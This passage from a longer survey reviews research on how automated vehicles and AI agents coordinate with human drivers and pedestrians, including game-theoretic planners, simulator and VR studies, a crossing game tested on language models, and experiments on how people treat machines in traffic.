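For example, suppose a driver wants to drive at 25 metres per second, but cares three times as much about matching the speed of the car in front, *s*. If the driver's reward is −(*v* − 25)² − 3(*v* − *s*)², the best speed *v* is (25 + 3*s*)/4. When the car in front slows to 21, the driver slows to 22. The driver slows by three-quarters of a metre per second for each metre per second that the car in front slows. Sadigh's planner calculates this kind of rate for every part of its plan, and can use the rates to adjust the plan towards the required reaction.

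Sadigh and colleagues show that an autonomous car will merge in front of a driver in the next lane if it accounts for the driver braking in response, but will merge behind if it treats the driver as a moving obstacle.

Ten licensed drivers then tried the system in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In some runs the automated car aimed only to drive fast and avoid collisions, while in others it also earned reward for a particular effect on the person:

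- To slow the person down, it merged in front of them.
- To make them change lanes, it straddled two lanes, so that they moved into the third.
- To get them to go first at a four-way stop, it backed up slightly.

All three worked, and the differences from ordinary runs were statistically significant. The planner found that if the car reversed, the driver's best response would be to go first, although nobody had programmed the car to reverse as a signal.

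People reacted in the direction the model predicted, but less strongly. The study had only ten participants, each interacting with one automated car in a simulator, where a crash could not hurt anyone. It is good evidence that a car can influence drivers in this way, but we can infer little from it about how often the influence would fail on a real road.

One set of weights can't describe every driver, since some would never brake for a merging car. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues had the car probe drivers to learn their type. The car keeps a probability for each type and earns extra reward for actions that are likely to reduce its uncertainty. Suppose a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, and the car nudges towards the driver's lane. If attentive drivers ease off 80% of the time and distracted ones 10%, there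 is an 89% chance that a driver who eases off is attentive. The car would learn much less by watching from its own lane, because both types would drive on. In their tests, probing identified drivers significantly better than passive watching did.

### Drivers who differ in generosity or foresight

A driver who brakes for a merging lorry loses a little time so that someone else can save more. Psychologists measure how willing people are to do this with *social value orientation*, which *RACE-SM* (2024) describes as an angle, φ, on a graph with one's own reward along the horizontal axis and the other person's up the vertical one. A driver with orientation φ maximises

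cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other's reward).

When φ is 0°, only the driver's own reward counts; at 45° both rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other's counts. If braking lowers the driver's reward by 2 and raises the lorry's by 5, the driver should brake when 5 sin φ exceeds 2 cos φ, which holds from about 22° to 90°.

In 2019, Wilko Schwarting and colleagues combined this measure with game theory to estimate what human drivers intend and to control an automated vehicle. A planner can't see a driver's angle, so it has to infer it from the driver's behaviour, as the Overcooked agent inferred its partner's type of strategy. In the case above, a driver who holds speed probably has an angle below 22°.

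*Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) uses a filter of this kind to estimate whether a driver intends to cooperate. In simulations based on recorded highway traffic, its planner succeeded in all 75 merges. This result is still consistent with a true failure rate as high as nearly 4%, and all the traffic was recorded in one place within 40 minutes on one morning.

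Whether drivers yield depends on more than their generosity. In *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that it's unfair to label drivers selfish from traffic data, because how people drive depends heavily on how urgent their trip is. They propose counting how often a driver takes a right of way that belongs to someone else. But both measures can mistake a local convention for a personality trait. Drivers who treated the busier road as the main one at the unsigned Belgian crossroads would score badly on either, and a planner might then wrongly expect them to push in elsewhere.

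*Level-k* driver models attribute the differences to how far ahead people reason about one another. In the merge, a level-0 driver in the next lane just keeps going. A level-1 driver brakes because they expect the lorry to pull out regardless. A level-2 driver expects the lorry's planner to be at level 1, where it assumes that traffic won't slow down and waits, so the driver keeps going.

A planner can assume a mixture of levels and update it during the encounter. Suppose half of drivers are at level 1 and the rest are at levels 0 and 2. The lorry indicates and edges towards the line. If 90% of level-1 drivers ease off and only 10% of the others do, there is a 90% probability that a driver who eases off is at level 1. This works well if the levels describe real drivers, but the planner can't tell level-0 and level-2 drivers apart here because neither usually eases off. They may react differently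 if the lorry pulls out, because the level-2 driver has seen it and expects it to wait, while the level-0 driver may not be paying attention.

### Learned joint forecasts

Designers can also train a network on recorded traffic instead of choosing a theory of how drivers behave. A *joint predictor* gives probabilities for combinations of movements. Suppose that in recordings of two cars meeting at a junction, exactly one goes first each time, and each car does so in half of the encounters. Separate forecasts give each car a 50% chance of going. Treated as independent, they imply that both cars will go in 25% of encounters and both will wait in another 25%. A joint forecast gives both of these combinations a probability of zero. The planner can then consider only the combinations in which its own car goes, and check what the other car does in them.

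This last step can make a planner badly overconfident, because recordings show what happened when people chose to go, and people tend to go when they expect others to make room. In the merging example, suppose half of drivers are willing to make room and half are not. A human driver who wants to merge can often tell which kind is behind from small signs, such as the car slowing slightly. Suppose human drivers merge in front of 80% of the willing drivers and only 10% of the unwilling ones, and that willing drivers then brake 95% of the time and unwilling ones 30%.

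In the recorded merges, the driver behind braked 88% of the time. But an agent that merges without reading the signs meets the two kinds of driver equally often, and they brake only 62.5% of the time. The agent needs the second figure because it measures the effect of merging, whereas the first measures a correlation between merging and braking. Suppose a merge is worth 10 if the driver brakes and −100 if not, and waiting is worth −5. Merging is then better than waiting only if the chance of braking is above about 86%. An agent that relied on the recordings would therefore merge, and would average about −31 per merge.

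The usual solution is to give the predictor everything a human driver would have noticed, so that it can tell the two kinds of driver apart. This works only for signs that the sensors detect. A planner can also learn the effects of its own moves by trying them in a good simulator, or by nudging other drivers and watching how they react, as Sadigh's car does. If the agent nudges at random moments, the timing is unrelated to anything hidden about the driver, so the reaction shows the effect of the nudge alone.

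Recent work also approaches the problem from the other side, by training a car to be easier for others to predict. Cole (2026), in *Post-Training of Vision-Language Agents for Decentralized Autonomous Vehicle Coordination*, started with Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that takes in camera images and produces a short chain of reasoning and a path. When four cars reach a junction together, models trained only on their own car's safety and comfort can end up in a standoff or a near-collision. Cole adds a penalty in further training:

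1. A small network forecasts what a neighbouring car would expect to happen next, in terms of positions, headings and speeds.
2. The driving model tries a group of four possible paths, and each one loses reward according to how far the outcome is from that expectation.
3. Training makes the paths that scored above the group's average more likely.

A car that intends to go should go early and steadily, so the others can safely yield. Cole had not finished training the model when the thesis came out, so there is no evidence yet that this reduces standoffs. The network that supplies the expectations also learned from only 21 simulated episodes, and drivers in a particular town may have different expectations. A car could become very predictable to its simulated neighbours by following a convention that no human driver knows.

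### Counting on other people's courtesy

A planner that predicts people will brake can take advantage of this. Trautman warned in 2013 that planning a robot's path on the assumption that everyone will give way produces "an obnoxious robot", and a potentially dangerous one. He therefore preferred a joint forecast, in which the robot also gives way, to one that conditions on the robot's plan.

The problem is mostly the planner's objective. Suppose merging now saves the lorry 10 seconds but delays five cars by 3 seconds each. A planner that counts only the lorry's time will merge, because the drivers behind will let it, while one that weighs everyone's time equally will wait. In terms of social value orientation, the lorry should wait if its angle is above about 34°. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues for building altruism into automated cars in this way,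 because human drivers vary too much for anyone to rely on their altruism.

A considerate planner still needs an accurate forecast of drivers' reactions to estimate how much trouble its move would cause. A car that never relies on anyone to slow down is also a nuisance, because it holds up the drivers queuing behind the stationary lorry. Human drivers rely on each other's courtesy in every busy merge, but unlike a selfish planner, most of them also let others in.

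Drivers may also stop yielding to cars that always push in, and a planner with a fixed model of those drivers would then keep merging into gaps that are about to close.

### When the driver doesn't react

The best-response model is particularly weak at predicting people who act from habit, since they may not yield more readily to a heavy lorry. Sadigh's model predicts that a driver will brake about 88% of the time if braking is better than not braking by 2 units of reward. If a heavier lorry raises the difference to 4, the prediction rises to 98%. The model therefore predicts the most cooperation in the merges where a mistake would do the most harm. A planner that searches through thousands of possible manoeuvres will also tend to pick ones for which the forecast is too optimistic, because those look best.

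The model may not need to describe how people think in order to predict what they do. Sadigh and colleagues fitted the reward to recordings of a person driving in a simulator, so it should reproduce that person's habits in similar situations. This is a reasonable expectation for an ordinary merge, and the ten drivers did react in the predicted direction. It is much less reasonable when a car backs up at a four-way stop, which most drivers have rarely seen. Training an agent by self-play while keeping it close to human data avoids assuming that people maximise anything, but it also depends on having examples of the situation.

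Whichever model a planner uses, its designers can limit how much yielding it may assume. If the car behind is closing at speed *v*, and its driver starts to brake after *t* seconds at a rate *b*, the lorry needs a gap of at least

*vt* + *v*² / 2*b*.

| Assumed reaction of the driver behind | Gap needed when closing at 5 m/s |
|---|---|
| **Brakes at 4 m/s² after 1 second** | 8.1 m |
| **Brakes at 2 m/s² after 1.5 seconds** | 13.8 m |
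| **Brakes at 2 m/s² after 2.5 seconds** | 18.8 m |
| **Brakes at 1 m/s² after 2.5 seconds** | 25 m |
| **Never brakes** | No gap is enough |

The first row assumes an alert driver who is willing to brake quite hard for a stranger, and the last is the fixed forecast that left the lorry stranded. Designers have to choose a limit between the two. If they choose the third row, the lorry may pull out 20 metres ahead of the car but must wait at 18 metres. A stricter limit protects slower drivers but makes the lorry wait longer.

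Even a cautious limit doesn't cover a driver who is looking at a phone, so the lorry needs to be able to abandon the lane change. It can edge over the line while it still has some of its own lane left, and check whether the gap is closing more slowly. After 2.5 seconds with no reaction, the car is 7.5 metres behind and would reach the lorry in another 1.5 seconds, which may be just enough time to pull back. The lorry has to start this test well before the end of its lane, where it would have no room to pull back.

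## Experiments in which people meet automated vehicles

The planners in the previous section depend on forecasts of how a person will react, and these forecasts can only be checked against real people. A wrong forecast could injure someone in traffic, so researchers mostly test participants with a screen or a virtual-reality headset.

### Fifty drivers in New York

Yang and colleagues recruited 56 licensed drivers in New York City, six of whom dropped out with motion sickness. The other 50 wore a headset and used a steering wheel and pedals to drive through virtual junctions, where they met an automated car. The junctions had no traffic lights, and both roads had yield signs. The researchers chose four layouts that had caused the most conflicts in pilot tests:

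- The cars approach at right angles and both go straight.
- The cars approach at right angles and both turn left.
- The cars approach at right angles, and the one on the right turns left while the other goes straight.
- The cars approach from opposite directions and both turn left.

The automated car matched the driver's speed on the approach, so that both arrived at about the same time. It then behaved in one of three ways:

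- The *learned* car followed a neural network trained on recordings of pairs of human drivers. As long as the network judged that it shouldn't cross, the car kept slowing down and checking again.
- The *always-yield* car slowed to a low, constant speed until it reached the edge of the junction, then drove through.
- The *never-yield* car drove straight through.

Each driver met all 12 combinations in random order. After each encounter, they rated on five-point scales how hesitant they had been about what to do, how relaxed they had felt and how stressful it was. The analysis covers the 544 encounters, out of 600, in which drivers noticed the other car. The table compares the two fixed behaviours with the learned car.

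| | Hesitation | Stress | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-yield car** | 0.39 higher | 0.49 higher | 0.55 lower |
| **Never-yield car** | No difference | 0.78 higher | 0.90 lower |

Yang and colleagues measured the size of each effect with *partial eta squared*, the share of the variation in answers that one factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. The car's behaviour explained 18% of the variation in relaxation and 15% in stress, while the layout of the junction explained under 2% of each. The car's behaviour explained only 2.5% of the variation in hesitation, and this effect depended on the layout and on who had the right of way.

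### Why constant yielding made drivers hesitate

Drivers found the always-yield car less stressful than the never-yield car, but the always-yield car made them hesitate the most. One driver couldn't tell whether it would creep through the junction or wait. Another called it "pushy aggressive", like people who inch forward to hurry others along. Twenty drivers called the never-yield car aggressive and 15 called it reckless, but one said it's easy to know who should yield when a car goes firmly.

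With the junction payoffs from the first section, a driver should go only if the other car is at least 87% likely to yield. Suppose half of all cars approaching at a crawl will wait and half will roll through. Both kinds look the same, so even after watching for several seconds, the driver can be only 50% sure that the car will yield. If the car stopped early or kept its speed, the driver would know immediately whether it was going to yield.

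The always-yield car never stopped, so the experiment is better evidence against an ambiguous crawl than against yielding. A car that stopped well short of every junction might have done much better, though it would still wait needlessly whenever the other driver was waiting too. One participant described meeting Waymo cars in San Francisco, where both sides stopped and "stared at each other for up to 30 seconds".

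After the drives, Yang and colleagues asked the 50 drivers what determines who should yield. Forty-six mentioned who arrives first, 36 which way the other car is turning, and 30 its speed. Only four mentioned New York's rule for cars that arrive together, under which the driver on the left yields.

The drivers had few cues for applying these habits, because the cars arrived at almost the same time and, in three of the four layouts, were making the same manoeuvre. In the fourth, the car on the right had legal priority but was turning left, and most of the drivers believed that a turning car should wait for one going straight. An automated car that used its legal priority there would break the local convention.

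Yang and colleagues attribute the learned car's success largely to familiarity. Drivers rated its behaviour 8.3 out of 10 for resemblance to real traffic, against 7.4 for the never-yield car and 7.3 for the always-yield car. When the researchers questioned drivers who had reacted strongly to the never-yield car, nearly all said they knew such driving well from New York. But familiarity can't explain the hesitation results, since the never-yield car was less familiar than the learned car and caused no more hesitation. Yang and colleagues accept that clear intentions mattered more for hesitation.

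All these results come from questionnaires. The simulator also recorded steering and braking, but the researchers left those data for a later publication, so we don't know whether drivers who felt hesitant also waited longer. The learned car would probably do less well in a city with different habits, as Yang and colleagues expect.

### Lights and movement

A light or screen on the outside of the car could remove some of this ambiguity. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) tested a band of light that pulsed when an automated car was yielding. Forty people met automated cars in virtual reality as pedestrians, drivers and cyclists, with and without the light, and nobody told them what the light meant.

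As drivers, participants came to an unsigned junction where German priority rules required each of three cars to wait for another. They entered the junction after 13.8 seconds on average with the light and 15.1 seconds without it. Cyclists already had priority over the automated car, and the light delayed them by 1.4 seconds, perhaps because it gave them something else to look at. The light did not significantly change how soon pedestrians stepped into the road. It therefore saved time only where the priority rules did not settle who should go first.

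Participants in all three roles trusted the car more and felt safer with the light. But every automated car they interacted with yielded, so trusting the light never put them at risk.

Many people on a real road don't notice a car's display in time to use it. For *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) sent a car around the University of Nottingham campus with its driver disguised as a car seat. The car gave way to every pedestrian. Its displays included an animated face that smiled and announced that the car was giving way. On some drives, the researchers left the displays off.

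Of 43 survey respondents who had been waiting to cross, 17 had noticed a display before deciding, and 10 said it had influenced them. When asked what had mattered most, about 80% named the car's speed, distance or position, and 16% named the display. Yet when asked what they would expect from a future automated car, they mostly described explicit signals such as gestures, lights and sounds. A designer who relied on those answers would overestimate how much pedestrians use such signals. The respondents were mostly young and had chosen to take part, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

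These results suggest that people read a car's movement by habit, whether a person or a computer is driving. In *Matching vs. Mismatching Signals of External Human-Machine Interface and Vehicle Kinematics*, Lau, Wilbrink and Oehl (2024) tested this more directly in virtual reality by making the car's external display contradict its movement. Pedestrians tended to rely on the movement.

However, a display can weaken this habit within a single experiment. In *External Human-Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, participants first practised with a display that correctly signalled when a simulated car would yield. The first time the display came on and the car did not yield, 35% of them walked into the road. *Crossing in the dark* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar failure affected people aged 18 to 35 more than those aged 64 to 77.

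Even an accurate display can mislead pedestrians. In *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2024), people watching videos of an approaching car repeatedly took a light that meant "I am braking" as a sign that the car would let them cross. A car may brake for many other reasons, so a display that shows braking leaves pedestrians about as uncertain as the crawl did in New York.

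### A crossing game at Tsinghua University

A car with clear movements and an accurate display still has to decide whether to go first. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, looked for the principles that people use to settle this, then gave them to language models. (This is a different group from the one in New York.)

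One experiment used a computer game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on straight paths that cross. Players can't steer, and use two keys to speed up or slow down. A crossing takes about six seconds. Ninety-six adults played in groups of three, together with a computer-controlled player, and never knew which of the others they were facing. This produced 3,456 crossings between two people.

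The scoring has three parts:

- Each player starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 points run out.
- The first player to cross gets another 50.
- In a crash, the vehicle scores −100 and the pedestrian −150.

If the pedestrian keeps a steady speed while the vehicle accelerates for one second and goes first, the pedestrian gets 50 points and the vehicle gets about 83. The incentives resemble those at the junction, except that every change of speed also reduces the score.

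### Five language models at 6,924 moments

The language models respond too slowly to play live, so Yang, Liu and colleagues tested them on recordings. They selected 6,924 moments when a human player had sped up, slowed down or held a steady speed, with equal numbers of each. The model took over from that player for two seconds and chose a new target speed every half second, while the other player's recorded movements continued unchanged. A separate network, trained on the human games, then estimated the chance of a crash and the chance that the model would go first.

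The researchers chose five small, fast models. Given only a description of the game, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick had a higher estimated chance of crashing than the human players, but not a higher chance of going first. Both chances were higher than the human players' for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and lower for GPT-5.4-Mini.

In another version of the instructions, the researchers told the model that, before choosing a speed, it should predict what the other player would do over the next second. This made almost no difference. DeepSeek, for example, held a steady speed in 66.5% of cases without this instruction and 70% with it.

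One likely reason is that the researchers required every answer to be a single number, so the model couldn't write out a prediction and then use it. This made the experiment a weak test of whether reasoning about intentions helps. The other player also may not have decided what to do yet. If both players are waiting to see what the other does, accurately predicting that the other will keep waiting doesn't determine which of them should go.

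Yang, Liu and colleagues also tried telling the models that their fear of a crash outweighed their desire to get across. This reduced the estimated chance of a crash but made the models overly cautious. Llama slowed down in 56.5% of cases, up from 39%, and Gemini sped up in only 17%, down from 34%. The scores already included a large penalty for crashing, so the new instruction in effect counted the risk twice. As in the first section's calculation, a heavier crash penalty led to needless waiting.

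### Three principles and how to measure them

To find better instructions, Yang, Liu and colleagues sorted the human crossings by the two players' combined score. In the best crossings, one player held a steady speed while the other accelerated and went first. In the middle group, both accelerated before one slowed down. In the worst crossings that didn't end in a crash, both accelerated and then both slowed down. The researchers drew three principles from these differences.

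**A predictable outcome.** A network forecasts the probability *p* of each of three outcomes, which are that the pedestrian goes first, that the vehicle does, or that they crash. The uncertainty at each moment is the *entropy* of the forecast,

*h* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

The entropy is 1.58 bits if the three outcomes are equally likely and 0.54 bits if their probabilities are 90%, 8% and 2%. The researchers added up the entropy over time and found that a total of 5.27 roughly separated the best crossings from the rest. Over a six-second crossing, that total is about the same uncertainty as a forecast that gives one player a constant 72% chance of going first and the other 28%.

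The researchers calculated each player's social value orientation (the angle described in the previous section) at every moment. A player who presses ahead has an angle near 0°, and one who gives way has an angle near 90°. In good crossings, the two angles soon added up to about 90°. The researchers interpret this as one player claiming priority and the other accepting it. In crossings that ended in a crash, the sum stayed below 90°.

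The formula uses only speeds. Let *A* and *B* be the two players' average speeds so far, on a common scale, and let *D* and *E* be the amounts by which their current speeds exceed the typical speed in the human games. The two angles are then

arctan(*e*^(*B* − *A* − *D*)) and arctan(*e*^(*A* − *B* − *E*)).

These angles add up to 90° whenever *D* + *E* = 0. Suppose the players' average speeds so far are equal. If one is now 0.5 above the typical speed and the other 0.5 below, the angles are 31° and 59°. If both are 0.5 above it, the sum is 62°. But if both are moving at the typical speed, each angle is 45° and the sum is again 90°, although neither has given way. The measure can therefore be used to detect when both players are rushing or both are holding back, but not whether they have agreed on who goes first.

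**Respect for the party with the advantage.** The player who started closer or faster usually went first. When neither had a head start, vehicles went first more often, presumably because they lost less in a crash. The researchers gave the model this principle without a formula, telling it to accelerate early if its starting position and speed gave it an advantage and to hold its speed otherwise. Later in the crossing, a vehicle could be more assertive, while a pedestrian should be more willing to yield.

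That last instruction describes how people played, but it would be a questionable rule for a real car because it gives priority to whoever would be hurt less. Most of the drivers at London side roads behaved this way, and the 2022 change to the Highway Code was meant to stop this behaviour.

With all three principles in their instructions, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama each had a lower estimated chance of crashing than the human players and went first about as often. Each principle alone also reduced DeepSeek's estimated chance of crashing. Respect for advantage helped least in this test, but it mattered much more when agents played against copies of themselves and had to take different roles.

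These results from recordings probably overstate how much the principles help. The instructions with the principles gave the model the current entropy and both angles, while the other versions gave it only positions, speeds and arrival times. The entropy came from a network trained on thousands of human crossings, so it gave the model useful extra information. The same network then estimated how likely the model was to crash, so the researchers were in effect judging the model by a forecast they had told it to make more certain.

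### Live games with people

The live test avoids the second problem because it uses real scores. Yang, Liu and colleagues trained small, fast networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each version of the instructions. Then 24 new participants played 18 crossings with each network. The reported comparisons imply roughly these average scores per crossing:

| Agent's instructions | Agent | Person | Total |
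|---|---|---|---|
| **Description of the game only** | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| **Predict the other player** | 47 | 32 | 79 |
| **Avoid risk** | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| **Three principles** | 51 | 68 | 119 |
| **Two people, for comparison** | 41.5 | 41.5 | 83 |

The agent with the three principles and its human partner achieved a combined score nearly four times that of the agent with only a description and its partner, and 43% above that of two people. The human partners of the agent with the three principles gained more than it did. An agent's own score would be a poor measure of how well it treats people, since the agent told to predict and the agent told to avoid risk scored about the same, while their partners averaged 32 and 60 respectively.

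Telling the model to predict the other player hardly affected its choices on the recordings, but the table shows that in live play the agent told to do so had more than twice the total of the agent given only a description. A small change in behaviour can matter a lot when a single crash loses the pair 250 points. The timid agent's total was about 28% above that of human pairs, and the three principles added only another 12%.

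Much of the advantage over human pairs may therefore come from avoiding crashes. If crossings without a crash earned a pair 125 points on average, the human pairs' average of 83 would mean they crashed about once in every nine crossings. No pedestrian would accept that risk on a street, but players who crash in the game lose only points and a few seconds, so they can gamble on going first. Yang, Liu and colleagues also paid the 96 original players according to their rank, which gave them some reason to compete with one another. Outscoring these players is weak evidence that an agent would handle a real crossing better than people do.

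The researchers also tried other ways of using the principles. In one, they built the principles into the reward of a reinforcement learning agent, which finished training with an estimated crash probability of about 5%, compared with 15% for an agent rewarded only for the task. But they also doubled the first agent's penalty for crash risk and rewarded it for its partner's expected score, so the difference can't be attributed to the principles alone.

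Networks trained to imitate the human players scored lower than the agent with the principles when the agents played one another. The network that imitated only the best crossings did worse than those that imitated a wider range of them, probably because it had never seen how people recover from a bad start. These scores are compatible with the New York result, where drivers liked a car that had learned from human pairs, because the Tsinghua researchers measured points, and an agent can feel familiar to people while repeating their mistakes.

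The principles, the threshold of 5.27 and the live test all come from the same game, with the same two paths and scoring. In the best crossings in that game, one player holds a steady speed and the other accelerates, which is almost what the instructions recommend. A simpler agent that accelerated when it started with an advantage and otherwise held its speed might have done nearly as well, and would have been a more demanding comparison than a model with no advice. Testing the principles with a second car, a group of pedestrians or a different scoring rule would show whether they apply more widely.

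The participants in the live test also believed they might be playing against one another, and none suspected that every partner was a program. This keeps the comparison with human pairs fair, but real pedestrians can often see that a car has no driver and may then treat it differently.

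## Experiments on how people change once machines take part

If people treat a car differently once they know it has no driver, data collected before such cars arrived will describe their behaviour poorly. Recordings from a town without automated cars show what drivers do when they expect to meet human drivers. When automated cars arrive, drivers have to form new expectations, and what they gain or lose by yielding may change.

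### Robot cars on a single road

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 150 pairs of people drive palm-sized robot cars towards each other. The players steered from home, watching through a camera on their own car. Only one car could use the road at a time. A player could pull off to let the other past, but doing so slowed their own car by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds, and in each round a player's bonus started at $1.50 and shrank until their car reached the far end. Anyone who crashed or took more than 30 seconds got no bonus.

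This is the game of chicken, which has two equilibria like the junction. Let *b* be the value of a clear run and *c* the cost of swerving. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, the player's payoffs are:

| | Other goes straight | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player goes straight** | 0 (crash) | 10 |
| **Player swerves** | 6 | 6 |

Over several rounds a pair can alternate between the two equilibria by taking turns, which gives each player 8 on average.

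Automatic steering changes only the top left cell. If both players go straight, the cars swerve automatically at the last moment, and each player loses only a little time. If this takes 3 off each payoff, both get 7. Going straight is now better whatever the other player does, since 7 and 10 both beat 6. So both go straight and get 7, although they could average 8 by taking turns. Shirado and colleagues call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating but both do worse if neither cooperates. It is one only if players lose more than half as much from an automatic swerve as from a manual one. If they lost only 1, both would get 9 by going straight and would have no reason to take turns.

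Some pairs drove manually, with only a warning before a collision. Others had automatic braking (which stopped the car once), automatic steering, or both. Half of the pairs in each group could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you!" The table gives percentages of rounds.

| | One player gave way, no messages | Took turns, no messages | Took turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
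| **Manual driving** | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| **Automatic braking** | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| **Automatic steering** | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

Taking turns requires one player to give way early enough for the other to notice and drive on, and the other to give way in a later round. Automatic braking slowed the cars, which gave players time to give way and to notice when the other did, while messages helped get the other player to give way later. With automatic steering, players drove faster and hardly ever swerved before the warning. They sent messages in only 15% of cases, compared with 42% in manual driving, and often passed each other before a message could arrive.

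Among players who could send messages, those with automatic steering earned about 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for those who drove manually. Players with automatic steering even earned more than players who managed to take turns. The automatic swerve seems to have cost them very little, and they may have dropped a convention they no longer needed.

The pairs with both aids are harder to explain this way. Shirado and colleagues made the automatic swerve pay less than a manual one for these pairs, so taking turns again paid best. Yet they took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, even when they could send messages. This suggests that the aid did more than change which choice paid best. However, the cars also protected these players from head-on crashes, so they had less to fear if they failed to coordinate.

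For another 30 pairs, the researchers switched automatic steering on or off after the fifth round and told both players. Players soon stopped giving way after it came on. When it went off, they didn't give way significantly more often, and they drove and communicated much as before.

Only 15 pairs lost the aid, and they had just five rounds to adjust, so the effect might have faded with practice. They had never driven manually together, so the experiment is evidence that an aid can keep a convention from forming for a while after the aid is removed. Testing whether an aid can permanently destroy an established convention would require pairs who learned to take turns, used automatic steering for a time, and then went back to manual driving.

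*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared these robot cars with virtual ones that had the same controls and rewards, in a study of 240 people in 120 pairs. The table shows the results without automatic steering.

| | Virtual cars | Real cars |
|---|---|---|
| **Crashed, no messages** | 18.7% | 11.3% |
| **Crashed, with messages** | 22.7% | 10.7% |
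| **Took turns, no messages** | 15.3% | 4.7% |
| **Took turns, with messages** | 17.3% | 24.7% |

Players crashed less when they knew the cars were real, and messages helped them take turns much more. Results from single encounters in simulators therefore call for caution, because people may coordinate less carefully there than on a street. With automatic steering, no pair took turns in any version of the game. One of these players explained that they were not "really concerned about the other driver", while players without automatic steering often wrote about what "we" did.

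In both studies, the two players always had the same aid and met ten times. Most drivers who meet at a junction never meet again, so they can't reciprocate directly.

### Whether people extend their conventions to machines

The players in those experiments were still playing with another person. In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues found that Americans playing against an AI expected it to cooperate but were more willing to exploit it than to exploit a person. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the experiments with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans.

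One of the games tests trust. The first player can end the game at once, leaving both with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can give both players 70, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The other game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players choose at the same time. The table shows how many people cooperated.

| | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
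| **United States, second player in the trust game** | 75% | 34% |
| **Japan, second player in the trust game** | 66% | 56% |
| **United States, prisoner's dilemma** | 49% | 36% |
| **Japan, prisoner's dilemma** | 41% | 42% |

The American second players in the trust game seem to have felt little obligation to return an AI's cooperation. Distrust can't explain their choices, because they chose after the first player had cooperated. In Bicchieri's terms, they also expected the AI to follow the norm, since 83% of them predicted that it would cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 6, those who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who exploited a person. Japanese players who exploited an AI rated theirs at 2.5.

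The difference between the countries was statistically significant in the trust game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed in Japan, so Japanese players may exploit machines a little too. The pattern seems to be common elsewhere. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, which concluded that people behave more selfishly when some of the other players are artificial.

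Nobody received the AI's points in Karpus's games, which may have affected how people played. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found in an experiment with 1,198 people that they returned a machine's favours more readily when they knew that a person would receive its winnings. Drivers might therefore treat a robotaxi with a passenger better than an empty one, but the experiment didn't involve traffic.

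These games test norms rather than conventions. People might extend conventions to machines more readily. For example, they might keep left for an automated car but not let it in from a side road. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* provides some evidence against this. It reports that people made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI in all five of its games, including a coordination game.

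### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

Pedestrians can exploit an automated car even if they feel as much obligation to it as to a human driver. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses crossing the road as a game of chicken. When a person is driving, the pedestrian usually waits, even with the right of way, because the driver may be drunk or distracted. A pedestrian who is sure that an automated car will stop can cross in front of it.

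Even a small chance of being hit strongly affects whether a pedestrian should step out. Suppose avoiding a wait is worth 1 to a pedestrian and being hit is worth −10,000. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the car fails to stop less than about once in 10,000 times. If human drivers fail once in 1,000 times, stepping out is worth about −9. If automated cars fail once in 100,000 times, it is worth about 0.9. So a pedestrian who has always waited would now do better to cross, even though the rules are the same.

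According to UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, this could slow automated cars in cities enough to hold back their adoption. His argument depends on the car having enough distance to see the pedestrian and brake, as he specifies in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. Pedestrians must also be able to tell which cars are automated, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. Otherwise, they have to treat every car as though its driver might be distracted.

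Some reports from California cast doubt on the premise that the car will stop. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* when he stepped onto a marked crossing in San Francisco. Fowler filmed more than a dozen such cases in a week, according to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*. A car also needs enough distance to brake. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old crossing between junctions in Santa Monica.

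An anecdote also supports Millard-Ball, though it concerns drivers. In a comment on Market Urbanism's *The 5% problem*, a San Francisco resident recalls that Waymo's cars were so deferential at four-way stops that human drivers began to ignore them. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the cars have since become more assertive.

None of this measures whether pedestrians cross more boldly in front of automated cars. A good test would compare how often they step out in front of automated and human-driven cars at the same crossing, and repeat the comparison as people get used to the automated ones.

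### Forecasts that change what people do

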